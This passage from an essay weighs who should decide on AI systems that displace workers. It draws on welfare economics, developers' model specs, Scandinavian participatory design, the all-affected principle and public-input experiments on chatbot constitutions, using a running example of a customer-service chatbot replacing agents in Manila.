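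Many economists would reject the comparison between pollution and lost wages. Smoke damages people's lungs, and nobody gains from the damage itself. When a company stops paying a worker, the company or its customers keep the money. Economists call this a pecuniary effect because it works through prices, and they normally treat it as a transfer instead of waste. If they counted it as a harm like pollution, they would also have to count the sales a shop loses when a rival charges less.

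This objection is right that part of the loss is a transfer. But Klinova and Korinek also list disrupted livelihoods, distressed families and early deaths in places that have lost work, and no one gains from these harms. The transfer also matters if no one reverses it. Economists can set it aside only if taxes can move the money back cheaply, and that assumption failed for the agents in Manila.

Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz developed this point in a 2020 paper on steering technological progress. If redistribution is costly, it can be better to choose a technology that produces somewhat less but leaves workers with more.

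In the earlier example, the chatbot left $10 million after $20 million of compensation to the agents. Suppose a drafting tool would be worth only $8 million but would cost the agents nothing. If redistribution is free, the chatbot is better by $2 million. If it costs $1.15 to get each dollar to the agents, compensation takes $23 million and leaves $7 million, so the drafting tool is better. The two are equal at a cost of $1.10 per dollar delivered. A fairly small amount of waste can therefore change which design is best if the designs are close in value to begin with. If the chatbot is far more valuable, as Mechanize's founders expect of systems that replace workers, it can remain the better choice even when redistribution is very wasteful.

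In 2023 the Partnership on AI published guidelines that developers can use without doing such calculations. They list signs that a system may spread prosperity, such as making workers more productive at the tasks they are paid for, and signs of risk, such as removing the core tasks of a job or moving work to people with lower pay. They include separate recommendations for organisations that build AI and organisations that use it, which is a reasonable way to deal with divided responsibility. But the guidelines are voluntary, and a vendor that follows them can lose customers to one that doesn't.

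The economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson address governments as well as developers. In a 2023 policy memo, they called for "pro-worker" AI, which would make human skills more useful and let people do new or more expert work. One example would be a tool that helped nurses do tasks that now need a doctor. They proposed taxing the employment of people and the ownership of equipment or algorithms equally, because American tax law favours machines. They also wanted public money for research on tools that complement workers, and a centre of AI expertise inside the government to advise agencies on what to buy.

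These proposals would reduce what a developer gives up by showing restraint, but they would not remove the conflict between workers. If a tool lets nurses do more of what doctors do, patients and nurses may gain while some doctors lose pay or status. Calling the tool pro-worker means giving the nurses' gain more weight than the doctors' loss, which is a value judgement even though many people would agree with it.

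### What a developer can foresee

Developers of general-purpose models have more trouble predicting who will gain and who will lose than the maker of a customer-service chatbot does, because the same model may help a school write lesson plans, a hospital summarise notes and a company close its call centre. Klinova and Korinek accept that effects which spread through trade and supply chains are very uncertain, and that scientists doing basic research face even more uncertainty. They suggest giving less weight to the less certain effects, but they don't accept uncertainty as a reason to ignore the question. They point out that people can act responsibly on climate change before anyone can trace a particular effect to a particular choice about energy or waste.

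The climate comparison works only in part. Scientists know that more carbon dioxide warms the planet, whereas a better language model could raise or lower demand for a given worker. A model builder can't reasonably be held responsible for each use, but it can see some broad patterns, especially when it makes its own products. A company that sells an agent to do an accountant's job knows more about who may lose work than one that only publishes research.

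For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed 57 people who work in AI and found that assigning responsibility for effects on society was one of four recurring difficulties.

### The rules that OpenAI and Anthropic write for their models

Developers also make choices about gains and losses when they decide how a model should respond to requests. OpenAI sets out the behaviour it wants in its Model Spec, first published in 2024. Anthropic does the same for its Claude models in a document it calls a constitution.

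In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) listed preventing serious harm "to users or others" among its goals, so third parties count. It ruled out helping with the gravest harms, such as terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, forced labour and mass surveillance, but did not include losing a job to a machine among them. Below these limits, OpenAI gave broad latitude to developers, meaning the businesses that build products on its models. It trusted that developers who imposed overly restrictive rules on their users would be less competitive. Competition may well protect users, who can switch to another product, but it does not protect an indirect stakeholder such as the dismissed agent, who was never a customer.

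OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, and organised it around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes two values that bear on third parties. Minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. The foundation, however, is faithfulness to human intent, which mainly concerns the people giving instructions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most rules remain defaults that developers and users can change.

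If a company asks a model for a plan to close its call centre, the dismissals are foreseeable, but the model probably would not object. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published in March, includes the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model dwells on the need for an ethical justification. If OpenAI wants this for a product that kills many of its users, it seems unlikely to want a lecture about call-centre jobs. The October revision of the Model Spec may not have changed much here. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

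He also noticed that OpenAI had moved its rule on controlling side effects from the highest level of authority to one that users can override. OpenAI uses "side effects" to mean things such as deleted files and unwanted emails, so the change has little to do with the labour market. OpenAI deals with jobs mainly as a matter of public policy. In June, OpenAI (2026) included the "workforce and economic transition" in its public policy agenda, alongside education and deepfakes.

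Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. In the constitution it published in January 2026, it asks Claude to weigh harm to third parties and society, including financial harm, against the benefits of helping. Claude should consider how likely, severe and reversible the harm is, and how many people it affects. Anthropic also asks Claude to treat harm it causes directly as more serious than harm that occurs through someone else's free choice. An employer's decision to dismiss its staff is such a choice. Claude might therefore mention the agents, or suggest retraining them, where another model would just write the plan, but Anthropic's guidance gives Claude no clear reason to refuse.

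Both companies make the final decisions about these texts. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change, and a group of staff from across the company, whom OpenAI calls "stakeholders", approves the final version. OpenAI also considers public comments and has tried more organised ways of gathering the public's views. Anthropic calls *Claude's Constitution* the "final authority" on its vision for Claude, and aims to keep its other guidance and training consistent with it. People outside Anthropic contributed to the text, as did several Claude models. Neither company needs the consent of the workers its models may replace, and there are few outside standards to hold them to. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) found in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that little independent guidance exists on how to write such documents.

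### Nobody elected the developers

OpenAI gives the best-known objection to asking more of developers. It says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but that it does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own. If it trained them to obey only instructions it considered good for society, OpenAI says, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". In the October version, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI adds that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides "what future society should choose".

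This worry is serious because a few companies supply models to very many people, and their staff are not a fair sample of the people affected. If the staff decided which jobs deserved protection, they might favour work they knew and respected, such as programming, over work they had never done. Voters could not remove them if they chose badly. A model that refused to help employers cut jobs would also be enforcing a labour policy that no legislature had passed.

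But following instructions also affects who gains and who loses. Employers give far more instructions about staffing than the people they dismiss do, so a model that helps whoever asks will mostly help employers. The developer has chosen this arrangement, though it may have good reasons, such as respect for its users' freedom.

A more modest version of the view avoids much of the objection. It gives developers a duty to find out who is likely to lose, to change the design where a small sacrifice would prevent a large harm, and to publish what they find, but no right to settle the harder conflicts. The social impact bill that California's legislators voted down in 1977 would have imposed part of this duty. Klinova and Korinek's questions suit this role because developers can answer them without deciding how much one group's income should count against another's. The answers matter on any standard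 that puts some value on reducing inequality.

The agents in Manila would learn from a published study that the chatbot will leave work for 150 or 300 of them, depending on where its threshold is set. The study would not settle which threshold the vendor should choose, and the agents could reasonably ask why the vendor should be the one to choose.

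## The view that the people affected should share the decision

If the vendor shared the choice of threshold with the agents in Manila, the agents could argue for 95 per cent, ask for a slower start or oppose the chatbot altogether. Chavez wanted something similar for farm workers. Even if the University of California had weighed the workers' losses carefully, that alone would not have answered his complaint that they had no say.

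Supporters of this view give three reasons, which call for different arrangements. The first is that people have a right to a say in whatever seriously affects them, which suggests giving them a vote. The second is that they know things about the work that designers don't, which suggests *consultation*, in which they give their views but others decide. The third is that decision-makers tend to discount the interests of people who have no power over them, which suggests a veto, or at least some way of deterring decision-makers from ignoring them.

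### A right to a say

A maxim in the Roman emperor Justinian's law code holds that everyone must approve what affects everyone. The modern version, which political theorists call the all-affected principle, holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. The political scientist Robert Dahl thought it was very likely the best general rule for deciding whom a democracy should include. He also saw that it could extend voting rights across national borders. Fung and Gray (2024) recount in *The All-Affected Principle* that a friend in Latin America told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in American elections because the results had such profound consequences for them.

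Before a group can vote, someone has to decide who belongs to it. The group cannot decide this by voting, because it would first have to know who could vote. Theorists call this the boundary problem. Most countries solve it by territory, but Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, argued that territory matters only because neighbours tend to affect one another. In *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), he argued that distance is no longer a good guide to who affects whom. The company in Chicago and the agents in Manila are a good example.

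Goodin pointed out that if only the people a decision actually affects can vote on it, who can vote depends on what the voters decide. If the company rejects the chatbot, no agent loses anything, so the agents would have had no right to vote on it. He concluded that everyone whom any possible outcome could affect should have a vote. But almost anything could be on the agenda, so this means giving virtually everyone in the world a vote on virtually everything. Goodin accepted this as the ideal but admitted it was impossible. As a second best, he suggested international law under which people could claim compensation for harm from others' decisions. Such a law could help the agents in Manila, whom neither country could compensate through its taxes.

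Other theorists see that conclusion as a reason to drop the principle. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but argues that the principle then cannot be used to draw boundaries. The philosopher Robert Nozick had a different objection. If several men want to marry the same woman, her choice affects all of them deeply, but none of them should get a vote on it.

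Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice*, answers both objections by counting only essential interests, which he takes to be people's interests in governing their own lives and developing their abilities. The suitors have no vote because giving them one would take away the woman's control of her own life. By this test, an agent who may lose her livelihood probably has a claim to share in the decision, while a customer whose wait may be three minutes shorter probably doesn't. This seems the most promising way to keep the principle usable, although people will disagree about which interests are essential.

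Equal votes would still do little for 500 agents outnumbered by a million customers. *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) proposes giving more voting weight to people whom a decision affects more. In its example, three people vote on three proposals. Each proposal greatly affects a different person, who wants it, and slightly affects the other two, who oppose it. All three proposals fail two to one under equal votes but pass under weighted votes, so each person gets the result that matters most to them.

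Weighting votes by stake still requires a value judgement, because the choice of weights can determine the result. Suppose that in the earlier chatbot example each dollar at stake carried one vote. The company and its customers would have 30 million votes and the agents 20 million, so the chatbot would win. This vote is equivalent to the compensation test. Angell and Huseby would not measure stakes purely in money, and they think extra autonomy matters more to people who have little of it. If that doubled the weight of the agents' votes, the agents would win by 40 million to 30 million.

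### What workers know, and what they can withhold

One argument for sharing the decision is that the people affected may know things the designers do not. A call-centre agent may know which standard answers are wrong, or which callers say they are fine when they are not. Some child welfare agencies use algorithms to help decide where to place children. *Which Humans?* (Mihalcea, Andalibi and colleagues, 2025) warns that leaving caseworkers, foster families and young people in care out of the design can lead to decisions that harm the children. Designers who want their system to work already have reason to ask these people. But they can learn from a caseworker without giving her a vote, so this argument alone justifies only consultation.

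The argument for sharing the decision becomes stronger when workers have reason to keep quiet. A call-center agent who explains how she calms an angry caller may be helping to train her replacement. Unless she has some control over what happens next, she would be sensible to say little, and the designers would learn less.

People with the most at stake tend to have the least bargaining power. Christiano analyses this problem in *Markets, Fairness, and the All-Affected Principle* (2024). When two sides negotiate, the one that can more easily do without an agreement usually gets better terms. An agent who loses her job may be unable to pay her rent, while a company that loses one agent can hire another. Christiano thinks people's power over an agreement should be in proportion to what they have at stake, and here the reverse is true. Managers may listen to the agents and understand them perfectly,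 then ignore them because they face no consequences for doing so.

This is an argument for *bargaining*, meaning negotiation in which affected people can withhold something, such as labour or consent, if they are dissatisfied. A veto is an extreme form, and Christiano also lists milder remedies. Unemployment insurance makes it easier to refuse bad terms, minimum wages limit how bad the terms can be, and unions let workers refuse together. In Germany, workers' representatives also take part in company decisions. He thinks workers need less of a say where the market gives them real alternatives, so the argument from power supports a veto only when weaker protections have failed.

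### Printers and cardboard computers

In Scandinavia, unions and researchers tried to put these ideas into practice when computers began to take over newspaper production. Their approach became known as participatory design. Its best-known project was UTOPIA, which the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union started in 1981 to protect printers and typographers, many of whom had already lost their jobs. Unions had previously relied on laws and agreements to limit the harm from new machines. *Designing Democracy* (Lundin, 2005) reports that UTOPIA's founders thought this was no longer enough, because existing machines often made good work impossible whatever an agreement promised. They wanted unions to develop their own technology.

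About 15 people took part in the project, including union members, computer scientists and social researchers. The printers laid out newspaper pages on mock-ups, with a wooden mouse, a cardboard laser printer, and slides and paper in place of screens, so they could find a tool's faults before anyone built it. They also used a box of waxed cards to try different ways of dividing the work. Bødker, Ehn and colleagues (2000), who had worked on the project, describe these methods in *Co-operative Design*.

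The group worked with a state-owned Swedish supplier that was developing a system for text and images, and studied a trial of the image system at the newspaper Aftonbladet. The mock-ups drew on what the printers knew. In 1983 the group published a list of requirements for new equipment and for the organisation of work. Unions then used the list in negotiations, where it relied on their power to bargain.

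That power depended on unusual conditions. The main funder was the Swedish Centre for Working Life, a research institute whose money came from a tax on employers' wage bills. A 1976 law had given Swedish employees a right to take part in company decisions. Even so, Bødker and colleagues recall that production did not change at first, because managers opposed the union's ideas about work and the union opposed the managers' technology. (An observer noted in 1990 that far more printers had kept their occupation in Sweden than in English-speaking countries, but strong unions might explain this without UTOPIA.)

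Later, Swedish unions grew weaker and unemployment rose. The design methods spread around the world, but mostly without the bargaining. By 2000 most developers at least said they supported involving users early. Bødker and colleagues wrote that they had become "more of designers than of politicians". After a project at the Danish labour inspectorate, they reflected on how easily people can be "seduced by a friendly atmosphere until the real power issues show up".

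### From being informed to holding control

Because "participation" can mean anything from attending a presentation to running the project, people need a way to tell the degrees apart. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation in cities, described a ladder with eight rungs. She did not count the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, as participation at all. Five of the others would look roughly like this for the customer-service agents:

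| Degree | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Managers tell the agents when the chatbot will start | The company |
| Consultation | Managers ask the agents which threshold they prefer | The company |
| Partnership | Managers and agents' representatives negotiate the threshold | Both together |
| Delegated power | Agents set the threshold within an agreed budget | The agents, within limits |
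| Control | Agents decide whether there will be a chatbot | The agents |

Arnstein's ladder doesn't account for the importance of what people get to decide, so they can rank high on it while deciding only a trivial matter. The company could let agents choose the chatbot's name but refuse to discuss their jobs. Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Stakeholder Participation in AI*, therefore ask five questions about any project: why it needs participation, what is open to discussion, who takes part, in what form, and how power is divided. They drew on 56 publications and interviews with 12 researchers and practitioners. Some interviewees who worked with public agencies said that legislation already required an AI tool, so the people affected could discuss how to use it but not whether to. Project owners also usually decided who counted as a stakeholder, so a company could give a real vote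 to people it had picked for how they would probably vote.

### The right to refuse

Some supporters of participation think affected people must be able to reject a system outright, because if they can only discuss its features, others have already made the most important decision. Mihalcea and colleagues recommend starting from the problem and looking for solutions that "may or may not involve AI". *The Values of Value in AI Adoption* (Cha, Wieczorek and Wong, 2026) reports on workshops with 15 people who design apps and other digital products. It treats not using AI as one of the designers' options, alongside using it fully or selectively, and calls for ways to give workers more influence over whether, when and how AI enters their work.

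One agent's refusal is unlikely to achieve much, since the company can replace her or buy the chatbot without her agreement. Refusal has more force when people can do it together, or when the law requires their consent. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples from outside AI. In India, 80 per cent of the affected families must consent before the state can take land for a private company's project with a public purpose. The Nagoya Protocol, an international agreement on genetic resources, requires anyone using the traditional knowledge of indigenous and local communities to get their prior informed consent. These rules protect land and knowledge that people already hold, so supporters of a veto over AI would have to show that a job deserves similar protection.

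With an 80 per cent rule, 101 of the 500 agents could block the chatbot. They could hold out for nearly all of the $30 million it is worth, instead of the $20 million that would cover the agents' losses. The objection is more serious if the system reads medical scans and finds cancers that technicians miss. Patients then have an essential interest too, and a veto would let a few hundred technicians keep better care from a million people. A veto also favours the existing arrangement, because patients have no veto over the current care that misses cancers.

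These are good reasons to reject an unlimited veto, but a limited one could avoid many of the problems. It could apply only to severe losses and expire after a year, or once the company had met agreed terms on pay and retraining. An outside panel could override it when a delay would cause deaths. The technicians could then force the hospital to negotiate without being able to stop the system permanently. But someone would have to give the panel its authority, and the technicians and the hospital could hardly both be trusted to appoint it.

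### Speaking for everyone else

A union is the obvious representative for people who already have jobs, because its members choose its leaders and it can call a strike. But it may protect them in ways that harm other people. For example, it would have good reason to accept a chatbot that takes over only the work of agents who leave. This would harm the people who would otherwise have been hired to replace those agents, most of whom will not know they lost the chance of a job.

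In *The Demos of the Democratic Firm*, González-Ricoy and Magaña argue that employees have a claim to share in running a firm, while outsiders usually don't. They point out that including everyone a firm affects would give its competitors a say in how it is run. Customers and competitors may suffer from the firm's decisions, but an employee also has to pursue whatever aims her boss sets. They add that laws can often protect the outsiders. Their view makes it much easier to decide who gets a say, but it could leave out many of the people the chatbot harms. If the agents in Manila work for a contractor, they take orders from the contractor and not from the company in Chicago, and people who never got hired take orders from neither.

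Choosing representatives by lot would bring in people no union represents, including customers and jobseekers. But a simple lottery would work badly here, because 100 people drawn from a million customers and 500 agents would include only 0.05 agents on average. The organisers would have to reserve seats for agents and for people looking for similar work. A lottery also can't include future workers who are still children, so someone would have to stand in for them. Delgado and colleagues found projects that already used stand-ins, such as teachers whom designers asked to think like children. In another project, a participant trained a model of their preferences, which would keep voting even if those preferences changed.

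Sharing the decision is easier for a single employer than for the developer of a general-purpose model. The company can find its 500 agents, while the developer cannot list everyone whose work the model may change. Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), who work in the Scandinavian tradition, mostly limit their proposals in *Participatory AI* to systems that people build on top of such models. They think training the models themselves is too expensive and too large in scale for any community-based process.

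Some critics doubt that more votes would solve the problem at any scale. Fung and Gray report the political theorist Anna Stilz's objection that a minority can vote on everything and still be too small to defend itself. Joseph Carens, writing about immigration, argues that what a government decides matters more than who takes part. Agents with reserved seats could still lose every vote, and might do better with a legal right to notice and severance pay. A legislature would have to create that right, and legislators would also answer to the customers and jobseekers.

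## The view that the public should decide through democratic means

Some people think the public should decide, either through elected representatives or through procedures in which every citizen has an equal chance to take part. They see legislators as the right people to decide because legislators answer to customers, taxpayers and jobseekers as well as to the agents. Economists who leave fairness to taxes also rely on a legislature, but only to share out the gains from whatever developers build. Supporters of public decision-making want voters to be able to decide which systems companies may use, and on what terms.

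Letting the public decide differs from letting the affected people decide. A public vote includes people with no stake in the chatbot, who know less about the work but also have less reason to favour either side. A legislature can also act before anyone knows who will be affected, for example by promising a year's severance pay to anyone replaced by a machine. The drawback is that "the public" usually means the public of one country. The agents in Manila would have a strong claim to a say as affected people, but they can't vote in American elections.

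### When people disagree about what is good

The argument for public decision-making starts from moral disagreement. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) considers it very unlikely that any existing moral theory is the whole truth. Even if a developer found the true theory, other people would still hold different and reasonable beliefs about value, and evidence and argument alone would probably not change their minds. Gabriel takes this point from the political philosopher John Rawls. A developer who built the theory into a powerful system would be imposing it on people who rejected it, and Gabriel fears that this could become a form of domination. He therefore looks for a fair way to choose principles rather than for the correct principles.

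Gabriel considers three approaches. One is to look for principles that people already share, though perhaps for different reasons, such as basic human rights. This approach works better for questions about torture than for questions about chatbots. Gabriel cites a review showing that 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines converged on a few principles, including fairness. But he points out that people can agree on the word "fairness" and still disagree about whether it covers only biased decisions or also who gains and who loses from the technology.

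Another approach is Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel tentatively suggests that people behind the veil might oppose large gaps between those who benefit from AI and those who lose. A strong version of this principle would require AI to do the most for the least well-off. If that version were applied globally, nobody could call an AI system aligned with human values until it benefited the world's poorest people.

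The remaining option is to combine people's views, for example by voting, and this can produce contradictions. Suppose voters rank three options for the customer-service company, and each ranking has the support of a third of them:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Chatbot | Drafting tool | No AI |
| Group 2 | Drafting tool | No AI | Chatbot |
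| Group 3 | No AI | Chatbot | Drafting tool |

If two thirds of voters prefer the chatbot to the drafting tool, two thirds prefer the drafting tool to no AI, and two thirds prefer no AI to the chatbot, whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. The problem is general. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule for combining individual rankings into a collective one breaks at least one of a few mild conditions.

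*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) describes how voting might help justify applying a value judgement to everyone, even though it doesn't reveal the right answer. If a developer could prove that its principles were correct, the proof would be justification enough. Nobody has such a proof, so supporters of democratic decision-making hope to justify the principles politically, on the grounds that the people who live under them had a say in them.

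Steingrüber and Baum are more doubtful about the claim that large groups choose better, which often rests on Condorcet's jury theorem. According to the theorem, if each voter is more likely than not to be right, and voters judge independently, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. If each voter is right 55 per cent of the time, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84 per cent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 more than 99.9 per cent. But real voters influence one another, and if each is right only 45 per cent of the time, the majority of a large group is almost always wrong. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer, which is reasonable for a question such as how many agents will find new work, but awkward for value judgements if people turned to democracy because they were unsure whether such judgements have correct answers.

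### Choosing without knowing your own position

Gabriel and his colleagues at DeepMind later tested the veil of ignorance in five studies with 2,508 participants (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023, *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*). In a game where players harvested trees, some from much richer fields than others, participants chose between an AI assistant that maximised the group's total harvest and one that helped the worst-off. Some participants knew their own position when they chose, while others, behind the veil, did not.

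People behind the veil chose to help the worst-off more often. They also tended to stand by their choice after learning how it affected them, which gave some a selfish reason to change it. Weidinger and colleagues found the same pattern whether people read a description of the game or played it. Concern for fairness, rather than political views or attitudes to risk, explained the difference.

The finding about risk matters because people might help the worst-off only as insurance, in case they end up among them. In the chatbot example, that motive would give the agents little protection. Suppose the chatbot's whole $30 million benefit went to its million customers, or $30 each, and each of the 500 agents lost $40,000. Someone who could be any of these people would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being an agent. On average she would gain about $10, so if she cared only about the average,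 she would accept the chatbot without any compensation for the agents, the same result as under the compensation test. Someone who cared about fairness to the worst-off would probably reject the chatbot or insist on paying the agents.

It's less clear how far the result extends beyond the game. The researchers told PsyPost (2023) that they had tested AI only as an assistant in a harvesting scenario, and that they would like other uses and more cultures to be studied. The assistant didn't take anyone's job, and people may feel differently about causing a loss than about giving someone less help. Participants also chose between two principles that the researchers had written, and neither was to maximise the total and then share it out.

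Real voters know whether they are agents or customers. They may come closest to choosing from behind a veil of ignorance when they vote on a general law before they can tell whether AI will take over their own work.

### A constitution written by the public

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, tried the more direct method of asking members of the public to write rules for a chatbot and then training a model on them. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things".

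Participants cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and irrelevant proposals. The researchers did not simply pick the statements with the most votes. They used software to sort participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, A and B, and scored each statement s by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement:

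score(s) = P(agree | A, s) × P(agree | B, s)

Suppose 95 per cent of group A and 70 per cent of group B agree with a statement. If group A is twice as large, overall support is about 87 per cent, but the score is 0.665. A statement that 86 per cent of each group supports has slightly less overall support but scores 0.74. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the second statement would qualify. Huang and colleagues chose this method to help protect minorities from the "tyranny of the majority".

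The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as 75 instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". In Anthropic's training method, a model writes pairs of answers and an AI system picks the one that better fits an instruction. Developers then train the model to give more answers like the preferred ones. The researchers trained a second model the same way on the constitution Anthropic was using at the time, so that only the rules differed.

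The two constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public's version emphasised objectivity and access for disabled people more. The model trained on it showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and performed about as well as the other model in mathematics and general knowledge. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it answered no and gave evidence, while the other model gave no opinion. Public input therefore changed the model's behaviour without making it less capable, although the researchers did not directly measure how closely either model followed its constitution.

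None of the 21 starting statements or the 75 final instructions mentions job loss or compensation. Anthropic's own constitution included an instruction to respect rights to work and to an adequate standard of living, but the public's version has no equivalent. The researchers had asked for rules about how a chatbot should behave, and few people given that task would think to propose compensation for lost jobs, so the omission doesn't show that Americans are indifferent to job loss.

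### OpenAI's survey, and who chose the questions

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the company's Model Spec. The model's rankings matched the participants' about 80 per cent of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the changes proposed in response, postponed others and rejected the rest.

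Like Anthropic's project, the survey was about what a chatbot should say. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) lists 12 parts of the Model Spec on which OpenAI based its requests, including fairness, empathy and the expression of uncertainty. None is about job loss or compensation, though one of the three requests the paper reproduces asks whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. Participants rated what a good answer should contain, such as evidence from trials and arguments on both sides, but did not vote on whether people who lose work should be paid.

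A company that chooses the questions can get real public input without risking any decision it cares about. OpenAI acknowledges that the requests it selected shaped the feedback and that it didn't check its final proposals with the participants. It also says it is less likely to accept changes to its highest-ranking rules. In 2023, an earlier OpenAI programme paid ten teams to design methods of public participation. Moats and Ganguly (2025) reviewed the programme in *Bringing AI participation down to scale* and found that the teams shared several mostly unstated assumptions. They suggest that other forms of participation may have to come from outside the technology industry.

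Defenders of these projects can reply that companies control the models, so no experiment could have changed a model without their cooperation. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) adds that companies have selfish reasons to go further, because sharing some decisions can harm them less than later regulation or a loss of public trust. This is plausible for rules about political speech, which a company may be glad to have someone else decide, but less plausible for whether to sell systems that replace workers, since a company could lose much of its revenue if the public said no. An independent body could set the questions for that decision, but the company would still have to accept the answer or be required to by law.

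### What the law already requires

A legislature can address questions that a company would prefer to avoid, and the laws it passes apply to that company and its competitors alike. So far, though, lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have mostly required employers to disclose information.

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a "high-risk" AI system on them. Public bodies and some private firms must also assess how certain high-risk systems could affect people's fundamental rights. The high-risk category includes systems that select, evaluate or monitor workers, but a customer-service chatbot is not high-risk merely because it replaces workers. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

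An older EU law, a 1998 directive, would do more for the agents. It requires an employer planning large-scale redundancies to give its reasons and consult workers' representatives on ways to avoid or reduce the job losses, whether or not AI is involved.

In the United States, the WARN Act of 1988 requires most employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. They do not have to say whether AI caused it. New York has its own version of the act, and since March 2025 employers filing a notice there have had to state whether automation contributed. In November 2025, US senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would require large companies to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor every quarter.

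The 500 agents would probably get two months' warning if they worked in Ohio, but these laws would give them nothing if they worked in Manila. Better reporting would help voters see how many people lose work to AI, though employers may not know or admit the cause. But none of these measures lets the public decide whether the company may replace its agents, or requires the company to compensate them. The two bills that California's legislators rejected in 1977 would have gone further.

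### The case against "democratizing AI"

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022) opposes the demand that more people should be involved in more decisions about AI, from design to use. He argues that the demand has weak foundations, because AI does not need the special kind of legitimacy that advocates of participation want to give it. He also argues that more participation would duplicate existing institutions. A country with labour laws, regulators and elections already has ways to govern a chatbot, so it isn't obvious why it should also hold a citizens' assembly.

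Himmelreich also objects that participation uses a lot of resources, which leads to injustices of its own. For example, people with free time may take part more than people with two jobs. He thinks participation is also morally short-sighted, because the public overlooks some problems. The public constitution's omission of work may be an example, although the way the researchers framed the task probably contributed. Finally, he doubts that participation is the right response to the injustices that lead people to call for it. He would prefer to make government agencies and the executive more democratic.

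Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, argue that developers can treat people as equals, and avoid dominating them, only by listening to those whose lives their systems will affect. This defence of participation doesn't depend on it producing better results. In one experiment they cite, groups used an algorithm to divide goods among their members. Letting people discuss and change the result made them think the algorithm was fairer, even though 80 per cent of the groups left the result as it was. Explaining how the algorithm worked had no such effect. Being able to object evidently mattered to them, but a company could use the same effect to make an unfair decision feel fair, which should worry supporters of participation.

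Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), who also criticize Himmelreich, argue in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* that eight common objections to democratizing AI are plausible at first but mistaken. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* shares the sceptics' worry that direct participation would be slow, expensive and a burden on citizens, so it recommends indirect democratic oversight. It also suggests that AI could make it easier for individuals to challenge decisions about them.

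Himmelreich's objections seem strongest against holding a separate public exercise for every product. They are much weaker against having legislators set general rules on displacement, which is close to his own alternative. His point about duplication also depends on existing institutions already deciding such questions. In the United States, at least, they mostly let employers decide whether to replace workers.

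### When most people gain

A public vote could still go badly for the agents. If a million customers each gain $30 from the chatbot, they could each pay $20 to compensate the agents in full and still keep $10. But majority rule also lets them vote to keep all $30, and the agents would then have lost their jobs without compensation through a procedure that many people consider fair. Even if the customers wished the agents no harm, few would have reason to find out that $20 each would cover the agents' losses.

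Anthropic's experiment had a safeguard for minorities, but *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) still describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The scoring method protects a minority only if its members vote alike on enough statements for the software to treat them as a group. If a national sample included a handful of call-centre agents, the software would almost certainly place them in larger groups. The method also tends to leave out the hardest questions. Two statements, one putting the common good ahead of individual rights and preferences and the other putting individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, lacked enough support across the two groups to become rules. Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve conflicts between the rules that were adopted.

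Legislatures have long been able to protect minorities by giving each person rights that an ordinary majority can't easily override. Severance pay could be one of these rights, and a majority is more likely to create it if many voters think they might need it one day.

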